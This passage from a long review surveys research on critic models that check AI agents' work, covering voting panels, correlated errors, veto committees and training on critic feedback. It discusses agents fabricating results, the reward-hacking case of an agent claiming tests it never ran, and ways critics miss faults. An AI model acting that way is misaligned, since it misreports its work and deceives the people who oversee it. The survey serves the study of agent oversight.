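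Neither team tested its critic on the other's tasks. An experiment that gave Opera's agents bare warnings on DeepSWE, or gave the HotPotQA agents specific diagnoses from a strong critic, would show how much the tasks matter. The existing experiments suggest that specific advice and a capable or well-trained critic contributed to Opera's better results, but they don't show how much of the difference came from the choice of tasks.

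It is also uncertain how much a critic would help the best agents of late 2026. Cadence improved the weakest of its three agents by 25.3 points and the strongest, GPT-5-mini, by 4.7. In Zhao and Li's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 60% to 66% with their larger critic, a difference of three tasks out of 50.

#### Computing cost

In most of these comparisons, the agent with a critic used more compute than the agent alone. Sonnet 4.6 used 0.41 million tokens per task with its critic, up from 0.26 million. LivePlan raised the cost of running DeepSeek-V3 on SWE-bench Pro from $0.05 to $0.15 per task. Cadence cut token use from 1.42 to 1.03 million per task in one harness by helping the agent finish sooner, but raised it by half in the other.

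A critic that triples the cost of a run should be compared with making three attempts without a critic and choosing one. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Mei and colleagues made that comparison. The February experiment compared interruptions with extra attempts only for a perfect critic, on HotPotQA. Choosing the better of two finished attempts would have gained 6.7 to 11.0 points there, more than perfectly aimed interruptions for every agent. For coding agents, these experiments don't show whether a developer should use extra computing to interrupt one run or to start another.

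## Experiments with several critics

A developer with extra computing power could also use it to run a second or third critic. This helps only if some critics catch faults that the others miss, and the harness still has to combine their judgements into one decision.

### Four ways to combine critics

Suppose the tennis club's agent has built a page for booking courts and is working on the reminder emails. The table shows four ways to use several critics.

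| Arrangement | In the tennis club's application | How the harness reaches a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that vote | Five copies of one model judge whether the booking page works | It compares the number of objections with a threshold, or averages the scores |
| One criterion each | One critic compares the page with the club's request, and another looks for errors in the test output | It averages the scores, or requires a pass on every criterion |
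| Vetoes at different stages | One critic must approve the plan, another the code and a third the finished page | Work moves on only when the critic at that stage approves it |
| Agents that criticise one another | The agent that built the booking page reviews the emails, and the agent that wrote the emails reviews the page | The agent that did the work revises it until its reviewer approves |

When the critics are copies of one model given the same work and the same question, voting mostly removes random variation between their answers. The other arrangements are meant to make the critics differ in what they check for or what information they have.

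*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares two ways of using 15 votes to check a proposed solution. In the first, the model judges the whole solution 15 times, and the system rejects it if the share of objections reaches a threshold. In the second, the model lists possible errors and then votes 15 times on whether each one is substantial. The error with the most votes decides the outcome, so one well-supported objection is enough to reject a solution even if the rest of it looks sound.

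### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models and mostly with ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

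The 60% can't be used directly to calculate how many faults two critics would miss, because it is not the share of questions that two models both get wrong. It is most relevant to a critic that checks an answer by solving the problem itself. Such a critic will accept a wrong answer from the agent whenever it has made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. The grades were too high for weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grading model.

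More accurate models also had more of their wrong answers in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better critics still make fewer mistakes overall, but a developer can't assume that two strong critics from different companies will make different mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this overlap does to a panel. Nine models from seven model families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, *φ*, into a number of independent votes:

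effective votes = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)·*φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 independent votes. If further judges were equally correlated, no panel could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

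The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous, but even on those where at least 80% of people had agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. On a task closer to a critic's work, choosing the better of two replies, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best judge 95.5%. A developer needs examples with known answers to identify the best judge, but with them may do better to use that judge alone.

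A law exam gave the same result with a larger panel. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

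Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. The rate predicted from pairwise correlations was 2.3%. These problems limit the accuracy of any vote, because a vote can't pick a right answer that none of the models gave. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only 17 problems.

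These studies weaken the case for adding critics that all answer the same broad question, but they tested models mostly on short questions. Peng and colleagues found low overlap on narrow criteria, which suggests that critics may overlap less when they check specific facts about a run.

A panel can also be biased in one direction. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) found that when votes were close, a panel of seven judges mostly erred by rejecting sound work. This was probably because the panel had more strict judges than lenient ones, and the strict ones were less accurate. A developer could detect this bias by testing each judge on a small sample of work whose quality is known.

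It may be more useful to investigate disagreements than to settle them by vote. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied several runs at the same long office-style tasks. It found that where the runs disagreed, one of them often had the right answer, while agreement could hide a shared error. Its system uses the same model as agent and critic. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, the system scored 6.7 points higher than a single run on one benchmark and 8.9 points higher on another. Part of the gain may come from having several runs to draw on.

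### Separate criteria

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic judges better when it considers one aspect of a run at a time. Their critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared successful and failed runs of the same command-line task by scoring each run separately on three criteria: whether it met all the requirements, whether the output had the expected form, and whether the logs were free of signs of failure. They then averaged the scores. They counted the critic as correct when it gave the successful run the higher score, so guessing would be right half the time.

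Critics using a single criterion were 75.2% to 76.4% accurate, and averaging all three criteria raised accuracy to 78.3%. In a separate test, asking the same question 16 times instead of once raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. Asking three different questions therefore seems to help about as much as repeating one question many times. Kwok and colleagues attribute the diminishing returns from repetition to biases that recur each time the critic judges a hard example. Both gains are small, and the tests sampled only 200 runs.

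The form of the score also mattered. Critics that had to choose a whole number gave both runs the same score in 26.7% of comparisons. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged 20 possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. In one example, the agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results. An ordinary critic with a five-point scale tied the two runs in 88 of 100 attempts and scored the correct one higher in the other 12. The averaged 20-point score never tied, and it was higher for the correct run 77 times and for the wrong one 23 times. Breaking the five-point critic's ties at random would have picked the correct run only about 56 times. However, the finer score also removes the ties that would have shown the harness when the critic couldn't tell the runs apart.

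The complete method, with three criteria and eight repetitions of each, picked one of GPT-5.5's five attempts at each task. This raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 92.1%. The critics only ranked finished attempts here. Averaging scores is less suitable for deciding whether to accept an attempt, because high scores for neat output and clean logs can offset a low score for a missing requirement.

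### Vetoes at different stages

When a critic can veto work, a good score elsewhere can't make up for a failure. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe a system for financial analysis in *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, in which separate critics can reject the plan, the code, the charts or the final output. They work at Isotopes AI, which runs the system for paying customers. A planning agent first writes down what a successful result must contain, and the user approves the plan. Other agents then write and run the code. If a critic rejects their work, they try again, and after repeated rejections the system asks the user for help. The critics use models from a different company than the agents they review.

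In one session, the system compared nine invoices from three suppliers with a company's recorded expenses. The code critic found that the agents had failed to extract the invoice numbers from one supplier's documents, the dates from another's and the dollar totals from the third's. The program would have run normally with these fields empty and produced a plausible but unreliable comparison.

Of 522 customer sessions, 130 passed every critic the first time. Another 337 were resolved after the code critic sent work back, 7 after the chart critic did, and 7 after the output critic did. Users rejected the result in the remaining 41, so Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report a success rate of 92.1%.

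These counts show what the critics objected to, but not how often they were right. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how often critics rejected valid work, because nobody had checked the rejected drafts. Their data therefore do not distinguish needless objections to sound code from caught errors. They estimate that 75% of sessions originally contained an error, but this treats every objection as justified. The success rate has a similar weakness, because it counts any result the user did not reject as a success, and users, like critics, may overlook a wrong total.

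They suggest that false alarms correct themselves, because wrongly rejected work will be approved after a few more attempts. But in their own small test, a single agent asked to verify five correct results changed three of them to wrong ones, which gives some reason to doubt this.

The paper also presents a calculation that treats the critics' misses as independent. It multiplies the estimated share of sessions with errors by the share that escaped each group of critics. The result matches the 7.9% of sessions that users rejected, and would do so however correlated the critics' errors were, because the rates come from successive stages of the same sessions: 392/522 × 48/392 × 41/48 = 41/522. The first group of critics resolved 88% of the sessions that reached it, and the output critic only 15%. The output critic's rate may be low because the remaining errors were ones that both groups tended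 to miss, or because that critic was weak.

On one invoice task with a known answer, the system gave the correct answer in 18 of 20 trials and a single agent did so in 6 of 10. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large in the system's favour would occur by chance about one time in 13. The system also differed from the single agent in its planning and tools, so the critics may not explain the whole gap.

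In sessions that needed repeated attempts, those attempts accounted for 38.6% of computing costs. These sessions averaged only about eight minutes of processing. Although the paper's title refers to coherence, its evidence is mostly about the quality of short analyses, and there is little in it to show whether vetoes keep an agent consistent over many hours.

### A committee with graded votes

A critic with only a simple veto must treat a vague doubt and a definite error the same way. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* by giving critics four possible votes. Their system, Paimon, plans and runs atom-level simulations of materials. These can take many hours of computing, and a wrong setting may produce a believable but false result without any error message.

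A committee of two copies of GPT-5 reads the full record of a subtask before the system submits a simulation or before an agent declares the subtask finished. Each critic votes Pass, Concern for a possible problem, Reject for a definite error, or Malicious if the agent knows it has failed and fabricates a result. The table shows the outcome for each combination of votes.

| Votes of the two critics | Outcome |
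|---|---|
| At least one Malicious | The subtask fails |
| At least one Reject, no Malicious | The agent must revise its work |
| Two Concerns | The agent must revise its work |
| One Concern and one Pass | The work passes |
| Two Passes | The work passes |

Either critic can therefore stop a definite error, but doubts lead to revision only if both critics have them. When revision is needed, another model combines the objections into one set of comments for the agent.

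Park and colleagues ran the system with and without the committee. On a task about heat conduction, the committee raised the share of correct simulation scripts from 72% to 95%. The usual mistake was leaving out an option that the analysis needed, and the committee caught it by comparing the script with the software's manual. On a harder task, depositing copper on a surface, the share rose from 19% to 34%. In a separate experiment on how fast lithium ions move through a battery liquid, the committee raised the pass rate of the last stage by 14.8 percentage points.

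These percentages are for scripts the committee had already approved, so about two thirds of the approved scripts for copper deposition were still wrong. The relevant rules were spread over two pages of the manual, which may have made the error hard for both critics to see. When Park and colleagues used a stronger model throughout the system, the share of correct scripts rose to 64%.

The comparison adds the whole committee at once, so it doesn't show what the second critic contributed. In the script tests, the critics were also more capable than the agent, which used the smaller GPT-5-mini. A single GPT-5 critic might have produced most of the gain.

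### When nothing can pass

Requiring every critic to approve can make approval impossible without anyone noticing. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) reports such a failure in a system that searched for a proof of an open problem. In the problem, an adversary erases some of the bits in a conversation, and the goal is to find the largest share of erasures a code can survive. The answer is known to lie between 3/5 and 2/3. The system's three runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694 in total.

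Whenever the proving agent claimed to have finished, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed the proof, and all three had to approve it. If a reviewer failed to return a readable answer, the system recorded a rejection, which is a sensible way to keep a technical failure from letting an unchecked proof through. But Claude returned no usable review for 10 of the 12 proofs that reached this stage, so those proofs could not have passed even if they were correct. The runs finished normally, and the records looked as if all three reviewers had read and rejected each proof.

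A similar problem occurs in programs that models write to check agents' work. *VerifierBench* (2026) found that 88% to 96% of wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every result for their task. A developer could catch many of these programs by testing each on one result known to be correct. A harness can also record a missing review as missing, rather than as a rejection, and alert someone.

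Having several reviewers did help Xu and colleagues in another way. Gemini approved three proofs that the answer was exactly 2/3, but GPT-5.4 rejected all three. If Gemini had been the only critic, the system would have announced a solution three times. The benefit of using a different model is uncertain, because no expert examined the three proofs and Xu and colleagues did not test whether a second Gemini review would have caught the same problems.

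The reviews then affected later work through the agents' memory, a shared library where the system saved useful mathematical statements from both proofs and reviews. Of the 93 statements it added, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. One reviewer pointed out that a calculation gave 4/9, "not 5/8". The system stored this correction as an established result, without the argument it was meant to refute. A later agent could easily mistake the correction for a fact about the open problem.

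Some of the 24 statements were true but useless, and others depended on an assumption the reviewer had made only to show that a proof failed. When agents consulted the library, 11.8% of the answers they received cited at least one of the 24. Xu and colleagues did not rerun the search without these statements, so they can't tell whether the statements did any harm. They suggest labelling each statement with its origin, or not storing statements from reviews at all.

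A critic may make a correct comment that still misleads the agent hours later, once the harness has separated the comment from the work it was about. Experiments on single answers can't reveal this risk to long-run coherence.

### Agents that review one another

In a team, each agent may review another's work while nobody checks whether the parts work together. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager and eight programmers all used the same Claude model. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude.

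In the main task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis cases the program caught and used the single agent's choice as the baseline. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program scored about 59 points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 with Opus 4.7, but only 1 and 5 with two other models.

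Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having the programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. In every case, a programmer had to revise a part until the reviewer approved it. They also tested versions that told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, and neither did telling all eight programmers that they were personally responsible for safety.

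Naming one programmer as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any programmer's files. This was effective with three of the five models and uneven with the other two. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. This combination also did best on a second task, building a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, although with Opus 4.6 the team still scored 8 points below the single agent.

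The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete sepsis program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher after a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours.

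That adjustment may exaggerate how much the behaviours explain. The language model that identified them from the records had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the teams used Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

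Unlike an ordinary reviewer, the safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could fix the problems it found. The reviewers approved one part at a time, perhaps before the other parts existed, so even a reviewer thinking about the whole system may have had nothing complete to test. The experiment had no critic that tested the finished program but couldn't change it, so it doesn't show whether the lead's wider view or its ability to make fixes mattered more.

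## Experiments that train agents on critics' feedback

In the experiments so far, critics advised an agent during a run or chose among finished attempts, without changing the agent. Developers can also use a critic's judgements to train the agent, which may improve later runs even without a critic.

### The problem of assigning credit

Suppose the tennis club's agent takes 800 actions to build the booking site, and the site fails its final test. Reinforcement learning makes actions that led to success more likely and actions that led to failure less likely. With only one result for the whole run, the simplest version makes all 800 actions less likely, even though a single misread setting may have caused the failure. Working out how much each action contributed to the result is called credit assignment.

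Errors in crediting or blaming individual steps average out over enough runs, because sound steps appear more often in successful runs. But long runs are expensive, so a developer may never have enough. A critic can help by judging individual steps. A numerical critic estimates the run's chance of success at each point, and a drop in the estimate counts against the step just taken. If the critic instead writes a comment, the agent can use it to correct the step, and the developer trains the agent on the corrected run.

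### Numerical critics far from the outcome

In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested how well a numerical critic ranks individual actions. They used the critic from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning, which predicts how much reward a run will still collect. They paused an agent partway through a task, sampled several next actions, and continued from each one several times. They then ranked the actions by their average results and compared the critic's ranking with this reference.

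On the household tasks in ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the critic was less accurate when more steps remained. In the third of cases farthest from the outcome, its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The critic could still predict rewards somewhat there, but not precisely enough to tell a good action from a bad one.

Part of the fall in accuracy may come from the measurement. Early actions often lead to similar chances of success, so ranking two of them from a few continuations can easily give the wrong order, and even a perfect critic would seem less accurate on early actions. The agents that Liu and colleagues trained also needed only about 19 steps for an average ALFWorld task, so the experiment provides little evidence about steps hundreds of turns from the outcome, where the problem is probably worse.

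Their remedy, SCALE, has the critic also predict the probability that the agent will complete the task. Let *δ* be the change in this probability over one step. The credit for step *t* adds up this change and later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor *λ* at each step:

credit = *δ*ₜ + *λ*·*δ*ₜ₊₁ + *λ*²·*δ*ₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose the predicted probability is 0.6 before a step, 0.4 after it and 0.5 after the next one. The run then fails, so the final value is 0. The changes are −0.2, +0.1 and −0.5. With *λ* = 0.5, the first step's credit is −0.2 + 0.05 − 0.125, or −0.275, so training makes that action less likely.

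SCALE adds this credit to PPO's usual signal, but gives it less weight when the critic predicts poorly, and none when the critic does no better than always guessing the average success rate. One part of the weight compares the critic's squared error with the squared error of that constant guess. If half of all runs succeed, the constant guess has a squared error of 0.25, and a critic with a squared error of 0.15 scores 1 − 0.15/0.25, or 0.4. SCALE multiplies this score by a second measure, the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain.

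The table shows success rates on the first three benchmarks and average scores on the last two, which test the use of software tools. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B on the first three and Qwen3-8B on the last two.

| Benchmark | PPO | Best other training method | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 80.4 | 94.5 | 97.4 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 24.0 | 64.3 | 66.5 |
| WebShop | 68.7 | 79.7 | 83.8 |
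| BFCL-v4 (function calls) | 36.3 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 26.7 | 50.4 | 49.1 |

SCALE did much better than PPO but only slightly better than the strongest alternatives, some of which don't use a critic. The ScienceWorld figures also rely on a lenient definition of success, under which a run that reached the step limit with any points could count as a success.

Some of SCALE's lead over PPO may come from differences in the setup other than the new credit. Without the success prediction, SCALE should be ordinary PPO, yet that version scored 43.3 on BFCL-v4, seven points above PPO. The reliability weight is a single number for each batch of runs, so it doesn't reduce the credit for early steps in particular, where the original critic ranked actions worst. A critic that mainly recognises hard tasks could also get a high weight.

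### Training an agent to use comments

In *The Lighthouse of Language*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to write comments, because an agent can't tell from a score what to fix. They call the method Critique-Guided Improvement. GPT-4 wrote the training examples with access to an expert's solution to each task. The critic, an 8-billion-parameter model, learned to write similar comments without the solution. At each step, the agent proposes five actions. The critic judges whether each one is useful, possible and efficient, grades it and suggests a revision. The agent then decides what to do.

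The table shows two agents' average scores on WebShop, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a game of crafting items from recipes. One agent had no training on these tasks, and the other had learned from experts' runs.

| Feedback | Untrained agent | Agent trained on experts' runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| Numerical scores from a trained critic | 23.6 | 56.1 |
| The agent's own comments | 10.2 | 34.1 |
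| Comments from GPT-4o | 32.3 | 54.0 |
| Comments from the trained critic | 61.4 | 62.2 |

The untrained agent scored 38 points higher with the trained critic's comments than with numerical scores, but the trained agent scored only 6 points higher. Much of the 38-point gain probably came from basic knowledge of the tasks, which experts' runs also provide.

Yang and colleagues then trained the agent to make better use of comments. In each of three rounds, they ran the agent with the critic, kept only the successful runs, and trained the agent on those runs and on examples that paired a comment with the action the agent took in response. Its average score rose to 74.2, compared with 58.2 for an agent trained on its own successful runs without a critic. Leaving out the paired examples lowered the first round's score from 68.5 to 50.4, which suggests that an agent has to learn to use advice.

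The critic was still advising the agent during the final test, so the 16-point lead doesn't show that the agent became better at working alone. Most of the lead came from ScienceWorld (78.4 against 41.4), and the agent did slightly worse on WebShop. Yang and colleagues write that they took 350 training tasks from ScienceWorld's test set, so some tasks in the final test may have appeared in training.

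### Training the critic and the agent together

As an agent improves, its mistakes change, and a critic trained on the agent's early mistakes may become less useful. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ECHO, a method meant to keep the critic's feedback useful as the agent changes. The agent attempts a task and gets a score between 0 and 1. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight separate comments, and the agent makes a new attempt with each one. Training then favours the agent's best new attempts and the comments that led to the largest improvements.

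The critic's reward counts an improvement for more when the first score, *s*₀, was already high. If the new score is *s*₁, the reward is:

ln((1.1 − *s*₀)/(1.1 − *s*₁))

An improvement from 0.10 to 0.15 earns the critic a reward of about 0.05, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 earns 0.29. Without this adjustment, the critic would get little reward for finding the last small flaw in a nearly perfect attempt.

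The table shows scores for Qwen3-4B. DeepSearch asks questions that require several searches.

| Training method | WebShop | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| Fixed critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
| Critic trained with the agent | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |

An agent trained with a fixed critic did slightly worse on average than one trained without a critic, and a second agent, Qwen2.5-7B, showed the same pattern. Training with ECHO took 11% to 25% longer than training without a critic.

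The fixed critic apparently had no training, so its poor results could come from a lack of skill as well as from outdated advice. Other evidence supports the idea that useful advice changes over time. On WebShop, the fixed critic helped at first but fell behind later. During ECHO's training on WebShop, the share of comments that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%, as classified by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

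Late in WebShop training, a new attempt improved the score by an average of 7.5 points when the agent received a comment from the critic, and by 0.2 points when it didn't. However, the critic had access to the first attempt's score and the grading rules, so its comments could give the agent information that it wouldn't have in ordinary use.

### Explaining why one action is wrong

In *CAST*, Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics for customer-service work, where a wrong action, such as refunding the wrong purchase, can't be undone. An agent based on Qwen3-32B attempted 500 retail tasks five times each. A group of models then labelled every action as valid or invalid and explained why, checking for invented information, broken rules and wrong tool choices. These models could consult the correct sequence of actions where one was available. The critic had to learn to make the same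 judgements using only what the agent knew at the time.

Small trained critics were much better than larger models given only instructions. Without a critic, Qwen3-32B succeeded in 31.7% of single attempts across the test domains, and it completed 11.5% of tasks in all four attempts. With GPT-4.1 as its critic, these figures fell to 22.8% and 6.0%. With the trained 8-billion-parameter critic, they were 30.4% and 19.5%, so the critic made the agent more consistent without raising its average success. The published counts imply that GPT-4.1 objected to about two thirds of the correct actions, compared with 15% for the trained critic. GPT-4.1 is from early 2025, and newer models may do better.

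Saeidi and colleagues also used the critic to produce training data. They had the larger agent work through the retail tasks again while the critic checked its actions, then trained smaller agents on the successful runs. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter agent working without a critic. Its training did not include airline service.

| Training | Retail, one attempt | Retail, all four attempts | Airline, one attempt | Airline, all four attempts |
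|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 6.1% | 32.5% | 24.0% |
| Successful runs | 27.6% | 12.2% | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Successful runs checked by the critic | 26.1% | 16.5% | 19.0% | 12.0% |

The critic added 4.3 points to the agent's consistency on retail tasks, or five tasks out of 115. Both kinds of training made the agent much worse at airline service. Results were mixed in two other domains, which had only 18 and 20 test tasks.

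### Learning from an agent's own corrected runs

The loss on airline tasks may have come from training the small agent to imitate a larger model. Mei and colleagues tested a different source of training data with Opera, their critic that follows up on each piece of advice until the agent has solved the problem. They used two sets of successful runs at the same 67 coding tasks, which Qwen3.5-9B could rarely solve alone. Qwen3.5-9B produced one set with Qwen3.8-27B as its critic, and Qwen3.8-27B produced the other set itself.

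Before training on the first set, the researchers removed the critic's notes. On the 4.9% of turns where a note had reached the agent, they rewrote its diagnosis as the agent's own reasoning, so that Qwen3.5-9B would learn to notice such problems without a critic. They then tested the trained model without a critic on 108 tasks from software projects outside the training data and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has a different kind of task and a different harness. The table shows resolve rates and the standard deviation over three runs.

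| Training data | New SWE-bench Pro projects | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7 ± 1.9 | 23.6 ± 1.9 |
| The stronger model's runs | 39.5 ± 1.4 | 7.9 ± 1.9 |
| Its own runs, corrected by the critic | 38.9 ± 2.4 | 25.8 ± 2.2 |

Both kinds of training improved results on the new projects by 10 to 11 points, but training on the stronger model's runs cut the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench by two thirds. Mei and colleagues attribute the difference to which model's actions were in the data. Imitating another model changes an agent's behaviour more than training on its own actions does, and a stronger model's runs seldom show how to recover from the weaker model's mistakes.

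This experiment is the best evidence in these studies that an agent can keep benefiting from a critic's help after the critic is removed, but it covers only one agent and one outside benchmark. It also lacks a comparison with the agent's own successful runs without a critic, so it doesn't show how much the corrections added. The corrected runs also provided more than twice as many training examples, though only about a fifth more text to learn from.

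### Turning real use into training data

Most real work lacks the tests that benchmarks use to judge whether a run succeeded. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for substitutes in 38,241 conversations between users and OpenHands, a coding agent that some of the researchers help to develop. They divided the conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to when the agent said it had finished.

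For some segments, the researchers could trace the agent's code into a software project. They measured the success of these segments by whether the project accepted the whole set of changes and by code survival, the share of the segment's lines that remained in the accepted version. If the tennis club's agent wrote 200 lines for the booking page and the club's programmer kept 150 of them, the survival score would be 0.75. Each segment gets its own survival score, even when several contributed to one set of changes. But only 4% of segments had one.

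To learn from the rest, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 label every segment for 24 features. Some describe the agent's behaviour, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request, and others describe the user's next message, such as a correction or a request to undo the work. They did not give o3 any data on whether the code had survived. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to predict the labels and, where available, the survival score.

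A critic trained only on benchmark runs had an AUROC of 0.45 for predicting code survival, slightly worse than guessing. The best critic trained on real use reached 0.69. One trained on survival scores without the labels reached 0.65, while two other versions with labels reached 0.51 and 0.54, so the labels didn't reliably improve predictions of real outcomes. The labels were more useful for choosing among eight attempts at a benchmark task. On the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the best critic picked a successful one 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. Over all 500 tasks, that is a gain of about 5 points.

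The critic was less useful for choosing training data. Wang and colleagues trained a coding agent on three sets of real segments, each with 3,673 examples. The agent solved 46.6% of benchmark tasks before training, 46.2% after training on random segments, 47.8% after training on the critic's top choices, and 50.4% after training on segments whose code had survived completely. With the critic's choices, the agent solved six more of the 500 tasks than it had before training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

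### Learning to satisfy the critic

An agent trained on a critic's approval may learn to get approval without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The tennis club's agent might learn that the critic gives higher scores to reports that mention thorough testing, and start claiming thorough testing without running the tests. Wang and colleagues name reward hacking as a risk of relying too much on a critic's scores, and Li and colleagues warn that the critic in ECHO could learn the quirks of the scoring system and pass them on to the agent. None of the training studies above measured whether reward hacking occurred.

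Most of these experiments had some protection against agents learning to win the critic's approval without completing the task. Critique-Guided Improvement, CAST and Opera trained agents only on runs that had passed the benchmark's own check, so the critic's approval was not enough. Real work often has no such check. SCALE's protection weakens over long runs, because the credit it gives an action depends partly on the critic's later predictions. If *λ* were 0.95, the actual outcome would make up 38% of the score for an action 20 steps from the end, but only 0.6% for one 100 steps from the end. The rest would come from the critic's predictions, so an early action could earn credit just by making the critic more optimistic. Retraining the critic on real outcomes limits this only if the critic learns to correct those predictions.

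Results from choosing among attempts suggest that a high score from a critic can be misleading. Wang and colleagues used the critic trained only on benchmark runs to choose among eight attempts. The attempt it scored highest succeeded 45.6% of the time, 12 percentage points less than a random choice. The agent had not trained on the critic's scores, so this isn't reward hacking, but training on them could have reinforced the wrong behaviour.

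Rewarding an agent for following advice would also be risky. In Opera's runs, Qwen3.5-9B often edited its code soon after receiving advice, but it solved only about half of the problems in two common categories. Many failed repairs would therefore have earned a reward.

The same risk could arise when developers collect training data from a product with a built-in critic. OpenHands has an experimental setting that sends the agent back to work until the critic predicts at least a 60% chance of success, with up to three retries by default. Some passing runs will contain real improvements, while others will only get a higher score from the critic. A developer who trained on all of them would need a separate check, such as code survival or tests the agent hadn't seen, to tell the two apart.

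## Reports from long software builds and AI-run shops

Most of the experiments above ended within a few hours and used tasks with a known right answer. Companies that develop agents have also published reports on agents that worked on software projects for days or weeks, or ran real shops for months.

Case reports can show how a system fails over days, including what an agent forgets, which corrections it acts on and how long a mistake lasts before someone notices. They usually can't show which part of the system caused an improvement, because developers change models, tools and instructions along the way and seldom run the old version for comparison. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) describes a related difficulty as the N = 1 problem. One radio station playing a song it shouldn't have proves that the failure can happen, but not how often. The companies also choose what to publish, and most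 of them sell the models or agents they describe.

### Anthropic's planner, builder and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described a harness in which three Claude agents build an application from a request of one to four sentences. A planner expands the request into a full specification that describes the product and outlines the technical design. The planner leaves out finer details because a mistake in them would spread to everything built on them. A builder then works on one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. A critic called the evaluator judges each sprint.

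Before the builder writes any code for a sprint, it proposes what to build and how to check it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on what counts as done. For the tennis club's booking page, the agreement might require that two members can't book the same court for the same hour. In one of Anthropic's builds, one sprint had 27 such criteria. Fixed criteria should make it harder for a critic to add requirements of its own, a common mistake in the tests by Peng and colleagues.

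When the builder finishes a sprint, the evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would. It also tests the server and the database, then scores product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score is below its threshold, the sprint fails and the builder gets a description of the faults.

Early versions of the evaluator found real faults but rated them unimportant and approved the work. They also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer who built the harness fixed much of this over several rounds of reading the evaluator's logs, finding verdicts they disagreed with, and rewriting its instructions. Human review therefore went into correcting the evaluator instead of checking every sprint. The drawback is that the evaluator was tuned to one engineer's standards, and the same engineer judged the finished applications.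 Even after tuning, it missed small layout problems and bugs in features it had not explored thoroughly.

### What the harness cost and what it improved

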